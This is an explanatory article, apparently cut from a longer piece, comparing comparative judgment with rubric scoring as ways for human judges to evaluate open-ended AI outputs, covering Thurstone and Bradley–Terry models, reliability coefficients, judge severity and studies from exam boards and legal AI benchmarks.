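# Comparative judgment versus rubric scoring for overseeing open-ended AI outputs

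## What does each method ask a human judge to do?

AI systems now write essays, legal memos, programs and proofs, and the people who oversee this work often have no answer key to check it against. Educators have long used two methods to judge open-ended work. In *rubric scoring*, judges score each piece on its own against written criteria, which exam boards call a mark scheme. In *comparative judgment*, judges see two pieces at a time and say which is better, and a statistical model combines many such choices into a scale. Assessment researchers have argued over the two methods for decades, and since 2025 AI researchers have begun to test both on language model outputs.

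In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a language model 30 legal tasks and asked practising lawyers to judge the results. One task was to write a memo to a company's general counsel about what happens to employees' share awards in a merger. Some lawyers scored one version of the memo at a time against a rubric of 23 criteria. They awarded points for listed elements of substance, structure and style, and deducted points for invented facts or irrelevant material. Other lawyers received two versions and picked the one they preferred. They could not declare a tie; under the instructions, anyone who found the memos equal had to follow a slight preference, "even if it feels like a coin toss". The rubric produces a score for each memo, with a breakdown by criterion, while the comparison shows only which memo the lawyer preferred.

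### Scoring against criteria

The memo's rubric is a list of specific requirements, each worth points. It comes from a collection of tasks built by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. According to Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), its lawyers weighted each requirement by importance and set penalties for common failures of language models. The score is the points earned, less the penalties, divided by the positive points available. A memo that earns 16 of 20 available points and loses 2 for an invented citation scores 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. Yang and colleagues wrote a version for AI graders, which are language models that apply the rubric in place of a person. In that version, the grader answers yes or no to each requirement and counts how often each fault occurs, so three invented citations lead to three deductions.

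Harvey interprets the result as the share of a lawyer-quality product that the model has completed. That interpretation depends heavily on the weights. Two memos can both score 70 per cent when one lacks a few minor details and the other lacks the point the client most needed.

England's GCSE exams, which students usually sit at sixteen, use levels of performance instead of a checklist. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) reproduces part of the mark scheme for English Language essays. This part covers vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling and punctuation, and has four levels of four marks each. Level 3 (9 to 12 marks) calls for "a wide range of sentence structures", while level 4 (13 to 16 marks) calls for "an ambitious range". The marker finds the level that fits, chooses a mark within it, and then does the same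 with another set of levels for communication and organisation. Markers must decide for themselves whether a range is "wide" or "ambitious". Exam boards try to keep these decisions consistent by training markers and by mixing scripts that senior markers have already marked into their allocations.

Both the checklist and the levels are *analytic*, meaning that the judge looks at features separately and adds up the results. A rubric can also be *holistic*, with one mark for the whole piece. Walland and Benton devised an intermediate form in which markers choose a level for each set of features but not an exact mark within that level.

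### Choosing between two pieces of work

In comparative judgment, the criterion usually fits on one line. Jones and Davies (2023) give examples in *Comparative judgement in education research*. Judges in one study looked for "the better writing", in another for the lesson report with the most useful feedback, and in a third for the script with the best conceptual understanding.

Walland and Benton gave their GCSE markers a longer instruction, asking for "holistic and intuitive" judgments. The markers were to read both essays and decide which was better, without re-marking either. They did not have to justify their choice, since a gut reaction was acceptable. The official assessment objectives still defined better performance, so the markers had more than personal taste to go on.

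An *Editorial* (2022) in the Cambridge journal *Research Matters* reports that some comparative judges, told not to mark in the traditional way, found they could compare only by marking. Their choices look the same in the data as those of other judges.

A single choice between two pieces carries little information, so each piece is compared with several others, usually by several judges. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the wins and losses into a score for each piece.

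Comparative judgment and rubric scoring usually differ in three ways. Comparative judgment is relative, because the judge compares one memo with another, while rubric scoring measures each memo against a standard. Comparative judgment is also holistic, while rubric scoring is analytic. The third difference is the number of judges. English exam boards typically pay one marker to apply a long mark scheme to each essay, whereas comparative judgment spreads the assessment of each essay over many decisions. These differences can vary independently. A judge can give an essay one overall mark without comparing it to anything, or compare two memos on accuracy alone, and a board can hire several rubric markers for the same script. When an experiment finds an advantage for one method, it matters which of the three differences produced it.

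### Judging without an answer key

Comparative judgment adds nothing when an answer key exists. Jones and Davies advise against using it for spelling tests and multiple-choice questionnaires, which anyone can score objectively. Harvey says the legal tasks of assessing risk, drafting documents and finding arguments are too complicated for multiple-choice grading, and that good lawyers may approach them differently. The outcome of a case is not a reliable measure of a brief's quality either. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong brief can lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side.

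According to Jones (2024), in *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, designers of mathematics tests long avoided this difficulty by preferring short questions with definite answers, on which markers agree. As a result, the tests assessed less extended reasoning and problem solving. An overseer of AI work can seldom do the same, because clients ask for open-ended work such as memos.

The lack of an answer key also makes it hard to say which method is better. Yang and colleagues argue that each method is itself a definition of quality, so neither can serve as the standard for judging the other. Researchers therefore have to approach the question indirectly, using three concepts.

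*Reliability* is the extent to which different judges would give the same work the same result. If one lawyer gives a memo 70 per cent and a colleague gives it 45, the score depends as much on the lawyer as on the memo.

*Validity* is how far the scores support the use that someone makes of them, chiefly whether they track the quality of interest. It requires reliability, but reliability does not guarantee it, because judges can agree on the wrong thing. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, recount a study in which school students and teachers separately compared reports of a chemistry experiment. The students favoured factual recall and the teachers favoured scientific explanation. Both groups produced highly reliable scales, with coefficients of 0.89 and 0.87 out of a possible 1, so those figures alone give no reason to prefer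 the teachers' judgements.

*Bias* is a consistent tendency in judgments that is unrelated to the quality of the work. It may be particular to one judge, as with *severity*, the tendency to score lower or higher than other judges, or the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences the scores on separate criteria. Judges may also share a bias, such as a preference for longer memos. Averaging the judgments of more judges reduces random errors but does not remove a shared bias, which can even raise reliability by making the judges agree more.

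### Four jobs for an overseer

How much any of this matters depends on what the overseer means to do with the verdict.

The simplest job is to rank outputs, for example to find which of two models writes better memos or which of five drafts deserves further work. Only relative quality matters, so a judge who is equally harsh on every draft doesn't change the ranking.

To accept or refuse a single output, the overseer needs a fixed standard, because the best of five drafts may still be unfit to send. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, set such a standard for a memo on a fictional $458 million takeover. An AI agent must search the company's files, find the contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and draft the memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 pass/fail criteria, and the memo must meet all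 of them to pass. The authors argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80 per cent useful, because a missing risk could change the economics of the deal. Harvey's 2024 scoring scheme would have given the same report most of its points, so someone has to decide how many criteria an output must meet as well as list them.

Locating faults is a separate task, for which the overseer needs a judgment on each part of the output. A lawyer who must repair a memo, for example, needs to know that it misstates a deadline on page three, and can't learn that from a low overall score or a lost comparison.

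The remaining job is to supply a training signal, meaning verdicts that a developer uses to train a model to produce more of what the judges favour. Grupen and colleagues point out that developers can use each criterion in their rubric as a reward during training. Developers can also use a pairwise choice, by making the chosen output more likely.

### Do people compare better than they rate?

The case for comparative judgment often begins with the psychological claim that people are better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time. *Comparative Judgement* (2023), an explainer from the English exam board AQA, uses the example of height. People would be unlikely to guess someone's height correctly, but they can say almost without error which of two people is taller. Jones uses the example of temperature, noting that it is hard to estimate a room's temperature in Celsius but easy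 to tell whether it is colder outside. Both credit the insight to Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago.

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) presents an equation that starts from the fact that judges are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone treated that inconsistency as a measure of distance. The more evenly the choices split, the closer together the two samples lie on the scale. The equation has no term for how well people rate single items, so it cannot by itself establish that people are better at comparing items than at rating them.

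In *Relativity in Human Judgment*, the experimental psychologist Donald Laming (2025) argues that people never judge anything in isolation: "all judgments are comparisons of one thing with another". Part of the evidence comes from a 1952 experiment in which listeners heard one tone at a time and had to say which of a numbered set it was. They made no mistakes with two, three or four tones, but errors appeared at five. With as many as fourteen tones, they did no better than if they could tell about five apart perfectly. Yet when people hear tones in pairs, they can distinguish some 2,000 steps across the same range of pitch. Laming also describes experiments in which people's estimates of a tone's loudness depended on the tone before it. If exam marking works the same way, a script's mark depends partly on the script marked before it, so a marker with a rubric is also comparing scripts, but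 nobody chose which ones to compare. Laming cautions that results with tones do not necessarily carry over to scripts.

Kelly and colleagues think that advocates of comparative judgment have taken too much from the psychologists Laming and Thurstone. Laming's remark about comparisons also described them as "little better than ordinal", though few people quote that part. People can say which of two things is greater, but not much about the size of the difference. Laming wanted exams to keep to questions that markers can score objectively. Thurstone worked with specimens that a judge could take in almost at a glance. A judge who compares two long texts has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on an internal standard, which the method aims to remove.

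In reply, Jones cites a 2015 experiment on peer assessment in secondary schools. When students gave absolute judgments of each other's work, the average correlation between assessors was −0.02, essentially no agreement. When they compared pieces of work instead, it was 0.86. These judges were untrained and between 12 and 15 years old, though, and experienced lawyers with a detailed rubric have far more to guide their scores. The psychology makes an advantage for comparison plausible, but direct trials are needed to measure its size for expert work on long documents.

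### From handwriting scales to language models

Thurstone named handwriting and English composition among the uses of the law. The calculations were awkward until 1978, when the statistician David Andrich recast the model in a simpler form. In England the method's chief advocate was Alastair Pollitt. In early studies, examiners compared paper scripts by hand to check whether standards matched between exam boards or from year to year. In *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system*, Pollitt and Elliott (2003) describe how examiners compared scripts directly with each other instead of judging each against a standard in their heads. Pollitt later argued that comparison should replace marking. Online platforms have since made large exercises practical, but exam boards have kept their mark schemes. AQA uses comparative judgment in research, for example to confirm that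 grade boundaries from two exam series represent similar standards, but in 2023 it did not consider the method a viable alternative to exam marking.

AI developers adopted pairwise choices to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard training method, people pick the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and its output steers the training of the language model. Rubrics came back in 2025 and 2026, often with AI graders applying them. Researchers wrote rubrics for medicine, law and research reports. Some used the rubric scores as training rewards and reported better results than with reward models trained on preferences. The legal benchmark that Grupen and colleagues released in May 2026 has more than 75,000 criteria written by experts. Other tests of professional work, such as GDPval, still used comparisons. Yang and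 colleagues observe that benchmark makers rarely justify their choice between the two methods, and that the choice often appears arbitrary.

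## How do judgments become scores?

Both methods treat a judge's verdict as an imperfect measure of the work's quality. Rubric scoring adds up marks, while comparative judgment infers how far apart two pieces are in quality from how often judges prefer one to the other.

### From choices to a scale

Thurstone's law turns judges' inconsistency into distances. It assumes that a judge's impression of the quality of a piece of work varies from one reading to the next around a typical value, which is *a* for memo A and *b* for memo B. In any one comparison, the judge picks the memo that made the stronger impression, so B can win even if *a* is higher than *b*, as long as the two ranges of impressions overlap.

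Thurstone assumed that the impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The difference between two impressions then follows one too, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((*a* − *b*) / *s*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference and Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, sets out the simplifications that make the law usable. In its general form, impressions of some pieces may vary more than impressions of others, and the two impressions in a pair may be correlated, as when a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both. The simplest version, called Case V, gives every piece the same spread and sets the correlation to zero. It also pools the choices of different judges as if one judge had made them all. Thurstone thought Case V fit for "rather coarse scaling" and doubted that spreads would be equal for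 material as varied as English compositions. Researchers mostly use it anyway.

The Bradley–Terry model is Case V with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. The two curves have nearly the same shape, but the logistic is easier to work with:

P(A beats B) = e^(*a* − *b*) / (1 + e^(*a* − *b*))

Rearranging the formula shows that the gap *a* − *b* equals the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. These gaps add up. Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 choices, and B beats C in 7 of 10. The odds are 7 to 3 each time, so each gap is ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The gap between A and C is then about 1.69, and A should beat C about 84.5 per cent of the time, even if no judge has compared them. If C is set at zero, B scores 0.85 and A scores 1.69. Adding 100 to all three scores would leave every prediction unchanged, because the formula uses only differences. The scores alone therefore cannot show that a memo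 is good enough. That requires including anchors, which are pieces of agreed quality, in the set.

Judges can test the predicted 84.5 per cent by comparing A with C many times. Ten comparisons would be too few, because even if the model were exactly right, A would win seven or fewer of them about one time in five. If A won only 50 out of 100, the three memos probably would not belong on a single scale.

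Judges with different standards could produce that result. If a third of the judges rank the memos A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. Each judge is consistent, but no set of scores fits the combined results. A single judge can also produce this pattern if quality has several dimensions. The judge might choose between A and B on accuracy, because that is where they differ most, and between A and C on clarity.

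With more than a few pieces, a program estimates all the scores together, finding the set that makes the observed choices most probable. As Jones and Davies describe it, the program starts from raw wins and losses and adjusts the scores repeatedly until they settle. A piece that wins half its comparisons against strong opponents ends up above one that wins half against weak opponents. If a piece wins or loses every comparison, the data can't show how far off the end of the scale it lies. Bramley notes that most programs extrapolate a score for it. An overseer should treat that score with caution, since the best and worst outputs are often the ones that matter most.

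### From criteria to a mark

A rubric score needs no such fitting. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the marks on each criterion, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the weights, then

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

Whoever writes the rubric fixes the scale in advance, and the choice of weights can decide the ranking. Suppose memo P gets 4 for accuracy and 2 for style, while memo Q gets 3 and 4. If accuracy counts three times as much as style, P wins 14 to 13. If the two count equally, Q wins 7 to 6. Comparative judges make the same trade-off in their heads, so nobody can inspect it, and each judge may make it differently.

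### What happens to a harsh judge

In the simplest model, severity comes straight off the mark:

mark = quality − severity + random error

Suppose a harsh marker, with a severity of 3, gives 12 to work worth 15, and a lenient marker, with a severity of −2, gives 14 to work worth 12. The weaker piece ranks first even though neither marker has made a random mistake.

The harsh marker would have given the two pieces 12 and 9, and the lenient marker would have given them 17 and 14. The better piece leads by three marks either way, because severity cancels when one mark is subtracted from the other. Severity also cancels in a comparison, because it shifts the judge's impressions of both pieces by the same amount. Bramley credits the proof to Andrich and points out that the cancellation comes from having one judge see both pieces, and would happen without the Bradley–Terry model. Severity therefore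 cancels in rubric scoring too, provided that one marker scores every piece in the ranking.

Only a constant shift cancels, however. A preference for long memos still affects the result whenever the two memos differ in length.

When several markers share the work, an analyst can correct for differences in their severity if some of them score the same scripts. If two markers score the same twenty scripts and one averages five marks lower, the analyst can add five marks to that marker's other scripts. Bramley notes that models from the Rasch family, which are closely related to Bradley–Terry, can also make this correction for judgments against a fixed standard. Severity is therefore a weaker reason to prefer comparative judgment over corrected marks than over uncorrected ones.

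Correcting for how each reviewer uses the scale can go wrong. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) describes two common corrections. One estimates a shift for each reviewer, and the other also estimates a stretch, for reviewers who use more or less of the scale. Real reviewers may fit neither. One reviewer's 0.2 might match another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 matches the second's 0.9. There may also be too few scores per reviewer to estimate a shift or stretch. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a program chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful".

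### How much of the spread is real

Each Bradley–Terry score has a standard error, which measures how far chance may have moved it. A comparison contributes *p*(1 − *p*) units of information, where *p* is the predicted probability that the piece wins, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information. A comparison between equals contributes 0.25 units, the maximum. A comparison that the favourite has a 91 per cent chance of winning contributes only 0.08, because the result is easier to predict. Ten comparisons with equal opponents contribute 2.5 units, which gives a squared standard error of 1/2.5, or 0.4.

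Scale separation reliability is the share of the spread in scores that such errors do not explain:

scale separation reliability = (observed variance − mean squared error) / observed variance

If the scores have a variance of 2.0 and the mean squared error is 0.4, the real variance is 1.6 and the reliability is 1.6/2.0 = 0.8. Doubling the number of comparisons would cut the error to about 0.2 and the observed variance to 1.8, raising the reliability to 0.89.

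Reliability also depends on how much the drafts vary in quality. If the same judges, with the same error of 0.4, compared drafts whose real variance was also 0.4, the reliability would be 0.5. A low figure can mean careless judges, too few comparisons or drafts of similar quality, so an overseer has to find out which.

The formula came from the analysis of ordinary tests, and for years researchers used it without checking that it meant the same thing for comparisons. In *Scale Separation Reliability* (2017), Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues checked it on data from 26 groups of judges. They split each group in half in many different ways, built a scale from each half, and correlated the two. The coefficient was a good guide to how well the two halves agreed. The researchers also used the whole group's scale as a stand-in for the true scores, and found mixed evidence on whether the coefficient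 showed how close the scores came to it. According to *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022), the formula can overstate reliability when judges hold different standards.

### Which pairs to compare, and which judges to trust

A hundred memos make 4,950 possible pairs, too many to pay experts to judge. Jones and Davies give a common guideline of ten comparisons per piece, or 1,000 in total for a hundred memos. Each comparison involves two memos, so each memo appears about twenty times. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* recommends 41 appearances per piece, based on simulations, because estimating the variance accurately takes many comparisons.

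The pairs must form a *connected* design, in which a chain of comparisons links every piece to every other. If judges compare tax memos only with tax memos and employment memos only with employment memos, they produce two unrelated scales. Comparing one tax memo with one employment memo would connect the scales, but the position of every tax memo relative to every employment memo would then depend on that one judgment.

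Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the choice of pairs affects the error. With *d* pieces and *n* comparisons, the total squared error of a good design grows in proportion to *d*²/*n*. Comparing every pair the same number of times achieves this, and so does comparing every piece with one common piece. A sparse design can do as well if its links are spread across the whole set. A chain, in which each piece is compared only with its neighbours, does worse because errors build up along it. Two clusters joined by a single link also do worse. For both designs, the worst-case error grows at least as fast as *d*³/*n*. Among the designs tested with online workers, comparing all pairs generally gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest.

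Within a connected design, the organiser can pair pieces at random or adaptively. An adaptive program uses the results so far to pair pieces that seem close in quality, because those pairs provide up to three times as much information as the lopsided match above. Jones and Davies still advise random pairing because adaptive pairing can inflate the reliability figure.

Analysts can also use the fitted scores to check the judges. Suppose the model gives A a 91 per cent chance of beating B. The *residual*, the difference between result and prediction, is 0.09 if a judge picks A and 0.91 if the judge picks B. Analysts square each judge's residuals and compare the total with the total the model predicts. A judge whose total is much larger than predicted is called a *misfit*. Analysts usually remove that judge's choices, refit the scores and see whether they change. In one comparison of mathematics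 exams that Bramley describes, removing a misfitting judge had little effect.

A judge whose choices fit the model poorly may be careless, or may have a different idea of quality. In the second case, someone should talk to the judge before deleting their choices, because the judge may be noticing something the others miss, such as when only one lawyer checks the citations. Good fit doesn't prove that the judges detected real differences, either. Bramley cites work showing that random data can fit this type of model quite well, so the reliability figure has to accompany any measure of fit.

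### What a comparison leaves out

A choice between two memos shows which one the judge preferred, but not by how much or whether both were poor. The model estimates the size of the gap from how often judges disagree, so if every judge prefers the same memo, the choices show only that the gap is large.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that direct comparisons may contain less noise than comparisons derived from scores, if people don't compare things by scoring each one and subtracting. If people did compare that way, asking for comparisons could never be the better choice. Anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by seeing which is higher, and by the data processing inequality from information theory, no such conversion can add information.

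They tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each task they recruited 100 workers and assigned each one at random to compare items or to give numbers. They then converted the numbers into comparisons. The 2015 paper reports these error rates:

| Task | Direct comparison | Converted from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
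| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |

Direct comparison had the lower error in six of the seven tasks. Differences in severity between workers cannot explain this, because the researchers compared each worker's numbers only with that worker's other numbers. The advantage was largest for circles, which people take in at a glance, and small for spelling mistakes, which they have to find and count. For taglines, direct comparison had the higher error. The spelling and tagline tasks are probably the closest to judging a legal memo. The errors in the last two rows of the table also include disagreement between workers, because neither of those tasks has a correct answer.

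A comparison records less detail than a score, so it has to be less noisy to make up for the loss. Shah and colleagues proved that, under Thurstone's model, collecting more judgments reduces the error of both methods at the same rate. The better method therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is and how widely the items vary in quality, regardless of the number of items or judgments. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers, measuring the noise, and then choosing.

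Thurstone's model gives a rough estimate of when comparing two memos is more informative than scoring them. If the memos are nearly equal in quality, one choice between them carries 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the information in the exact difference between two equally noisy scores. Comparing is therefore more informative if it cuts the variance of the noise by more than about 36 per cent. When different markers score the two memos, differences in their severity add noise to the scores, which can easily be enough to make comparing better. If one marker scores both, comparing is better only if the judgments themselves are sufficiently less noisy.

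In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two language models judged six candidate replies in each of 300 situations. Their verdicts correlated at 0.71 when they compared replies directly and at 0.36 when they scored each one separately. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* judgments as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between single judgments. To reach a reliability of 0.8, separate scoring would need about seven grader calls per reply, and comparison about 1.6. Accuracy improved much less, with comparisons matching the majority of human rankings 73 per cent of the time, against 63 to 69 per cent for separate scores. Much of the extra agreement between the models was therefore not agreement with people.

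### Later replies

Wang and Shah argue that reviewers' scores can hold useful information beyond the order in which each reviewer ranks the work, even when nobody knows how reviewers use the scale. Suppose the harsh and lenient markers from the earlier example are each randomly assigned one of the two pieces. Neither marker has compared anything, so a method that keeps only rankings can only guess at random. If the harsh marker gets the better piece, the marks are 12 and 14, and the worse piece leads by 2. If the lenient marker gets it, the marks are 17 and 9, and the better piece leads by 8. The better piece's lead is larger because each marker, however harsh, gives better work a higher mark.

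Wang and Shah's rule exploits this by choosing the higher-scored piece with a probability that rises with the gap. In one version, that probability is 5/6 for a gap of 2 and 17/18 for a gap of 8. The rule then picks the better piece 1/6 of the time in the first case, where it has the lower score, and 17/18 of the time in the second, or about 56 per cent overall. They prove that the rule does better than a coin flip for any pattern of severity, as long as each reviewer scores better work higher. The advantage may be slight, though, and an overseer who can show both pieces to one judge has little need for the rule.

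Coarse scores lose much more. In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) consider judges who only pass or fail each item, each with a private threshold. A judge gives two memos different verdicts only if the judge's threshold falls between them. Ranking *n* items almost perfectly requires a number of judges that grows as *n*², but a number of comparisons that grows only as *n* log *n*. Doubling the set thus quadruples the number of judges needed, but only slightly more than doubles the comparisons. The proof assumes that judges never make mistakes and agree on the true order. The result matters most for single pass/fail verdicts and short scales, since a rubric with dozens of criteria separates memos much more finely.

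The newest contribution, *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026), recommends using both ratings and comparisons. It treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item at the judge's neutral point, which puts both kinds of judgment on one scale. In the paper's first simulations, mixing the two brought no benefit, and comparisons alone were slightly ahead. Mixing helped when a few items were far better than the rest, accuracy about the top items mattered most, and each comparison used several times as much of the budget as a rating. Under those conditions, the program used ratings to find the promising items and spent the comparisons mainly on those. In one such simulation, with a large budget and each comparison using eight times as much of it as a rating, a measure of accuracy weighted towards the top items rose from about 0.6 with either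 method alone to over 0.9 with a mixture. The exact split made little difference as long as each method got at least a tenth of the budget.

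## Which method gives more repeatable results?

The published figures for the two methods measure different things, and most of comparative judgment's apparent advantage disappears in a fair comparison. According to *Rank ordering versus marking* (Holmes, Black and Morin, 2017), a report from England's exam regulator Ofqual, comparative judgment studies typically produce a reliability above 0.8 and often above 0.9. The report also found that when examiners marked history answers against a mark scheme, their marks correlated with each other at about 0.5 on questions about historical sources and about 0.7 on ordinary essays.

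### How many comparisons a scale needs

In *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 assessments and found that reliability rose with the number of comparisons. Each piece of work had to be compared 10 to 14 times to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 times to reach 0.90. Panels of experts or students' peers were more likely than panels of novices to reach a plateau, where many more comparisons add little reliability.

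In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) gathered the raw data from 101 sets of comparisons. About three quarters came from education, and the rest covered subjects including cold-brew coffee and posts in the Brazilian government. The researchers recalculated every reliability figure because some published ones may have used a wrong formula. The median scale separation reliability was 0.91, but the median correlation between scales from two random halves of the judges was 0.79.

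Much of that difference arises because each half has only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula raises 0.79 to 2 × 0.79 / 1.79, or 0.88, for the full group. Kinnear and colleagues note that the formula's rationale doesn't strictly apply to comparisons, but the corrected figures were much closer to the scale separation reliability.

They also tested how well the coefficient predicts how closely new judges would reproduce the results, using the 64 sets in which no adaptive program had chosen the pairs. They calculated the coefficient from one half of the judges and compared it with the correlation between the two halves. Where the coefficient was above 0.8, the halves correlated above 0.7 in 32 of 35 cases. They therefore recommend a minimum of 0.8, instead of the usual 0.7, and support the common guideline of about twenty appearances per piece.

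The number of times each piece appeared explained only 28 per cent of the variation in the coefficient, so collecting more comparisons does not guarantee a reliable scale. In three taste tests, of coffee, ice cream and pizza, the coefficient stayed below 0.8 even though each product appeared more than 100 times. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that this is because consumers like different things. An overseer whose judges disagree about what makes a good memo could also get an unreliable scale, even with many comparisons.

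*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* recommends 41 appearances for a different purpose, which is to estimate reliability accurately, whether it is high or low. With fewer appearances, the scores may still be good, but the reliability coefficient is a poor guide to whether they are. Even with 41, the coefficient can fall as much as 0.10 below the true value. Reducing that margin to 0.05 takes 72 appearances, and 0.03 takes 112.

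| Recommendation | Aim | Appearances per piece | Comparisons for 100 memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues | Reliability of 0.70 | 10–14 | 500–700 |
| Kinnear and colleagues | Reliability of 0.80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Verhavert and colleagues | Reliability of 0.90 | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 |
| *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* | An accurate estimate of the reliability | 41 | 2,050 |

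The figure of 41 is deliberately cautious because it comes from the hardest conditions in the simulations, with only 20 pieces and small real differences in quality. Twenty appearances are probably enough for a hundred student essays of mixed quality. An overseer comparing twenty drafts from one model may be much closer to the hardest conditions, since those drafts can be very similar.

### Pooled scales and single markers

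Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, conclude that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work in relatively similar ways. Ekvall Hansson, Svensson and colleagues (2014), in *Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement of Rubrics for Assessment of Scientific Writing*, had three people score 37 master's projects in medicine and measured a reliability of 0.76. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few projects; its confidence interval is 0.59 to 0.87. In the Ofqual data, the average correlation between two markers ranged from 0.45 to 0.75 across the questions on three history papers.

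A correlation between two markers measures how well one person's marks match another's. Scale separation reliability describes a scale that pools a whole panel's choices, and pooling cancels out much of each judge's random error. Researchers therefore have to hold the amount of pooling constant to measure how comparison itself affects repeatability.

Holmes and colleagues came close to doing this. They took 60 answers to each of three questions from AS history, an exam that students in England usually sit at seventeen. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners judged the answers in two ways. In one task, each examiner ranked all 60 answers by quality, starting from six or seven anchors that the principal examiner had chosen. In the other, each examiner made 60 online comparisons between pairs of answers. In both tasks, the examiners used a diagram of what makes a good historical answer instead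 of the mark scheme. The researchers already had marks for the same answers from a separate exercise, in which six to eight examiners used the ordinary mark scheme.

Each examiner produced a separate ranking, so the researchers could correlate two examiners' rankings as they would two sets of marks. The average correlation between examiners was 0.52 for ranking and 0.53 for marking. Agreement with the principal examiner was 0.59 for ranking and 0.57 for marking, a difference well within what chance could produce. Judging answers against each other did not make individual examiners noticeably more consistent.

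The two groups weren't evenly matched, though. The markers were experienced, while most of the rankers had never marked that paper and all of them had to learn the diagram in a day. The few experienced rankers agreed with the principal examiner at 0.66, against 0.58 for the newcomers. That difference could also be chance, but ranking may have done slightly worse here than it would have with equally experienced examiners.

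The pooled comparisons reached a reliability of 0.87 to 0.88, with each answer appearing 23 to 27 times. Holmes and colleagues decline to set these figures against the 0.53 for marking, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows why. If two markers correlate at 0.53, the average of six markers has a reliability of

6 × 0.53 / (1 + 5 × 0.53) = 0.87

Six ordinary markers would therefore produce a scale about as repeatable as the one from the whole comparison exercise. This calculation is rough because the two coefficients measure slightly different things, but it accounts for nearly all of the comparison method's apparent advantage.

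The formula also shows how many appearances in comparisons give the same reliability as one mark. The ratio *r*/(1 − *r*), which is the reliable part of the variation divided by the error, grows in proportion to the number of judgments. On one question, 27 appearances gave a reliability of 0.88 and so a ratio of 7.3, or 0.27 per appearance. A single mark on that question had a correlation of 0.52 and so a ratio of 1.08, about the same as four appearances.

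Holmes and colleagues reached a similar figure in a different way. They used *predictive value*, the correlation between a set of scores and another measure of the same ability, in this case the students' marks on the other part of the history exam. Random error in scores weakens their correlation with other measures, so predictive value can be used to compare methods whose reliability coefficients aren't comparable. When all the judgments were pooled, marking, ranking and comparing had almost the same predictive value, with averages of 0.56 to 0.58 across the three questions.

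The researchers then discarded judgments at random to find how few were needed. On one question, marks from a single marker had a predictive value of about 0.47, compared with 0.54 for two markers and 0.57 for three. Comparisons matched the predictive value of one marker when each answer appeared 4.2 times on average, and that of two markers at 5.0 times.

Each comparison took about five minutes, or two and a half minutes per answer, so matching one marker took about ten and a half minutes per answer. Ranking took about 15 minutes per answer. The researchers had no times for marking and assumed it was slightly quicker than ranking. On that assumption, comparison takes about as long as single marking and less than half as long as double marking (12.5 minutes per answer, compared with 30).

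The saving on double marking looks too large. Under the exchange rate above, matching two markers should take twice as many comparisons as matching one, but here it took only a fifth more, probably because the Bradley–Terry model was close to failing at the lower number. Reliability became erratic with fewer than about 150 comparisons in total, and matching double marking took 155. Holmes and colleagues accept that a real exam would need many extra comparisons for safety.

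### When the program chooses the pairs

*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* reports that Pollitt's claim that comparative judgment is more reliable than rubric scoring was based on a study that used adaptive pairing. Bramley simulated the method and concluded that the adaptive pairing itself was inflating the reported reliabilities.

The inflation starts when a piece wins its early comparisons by chance. It gets a high provisional score, and the program then pairs it mainly with other high scorers, so it is seldom compared with the middling pieces that could show the early wins were luck. Scores end up too far apart, and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality.

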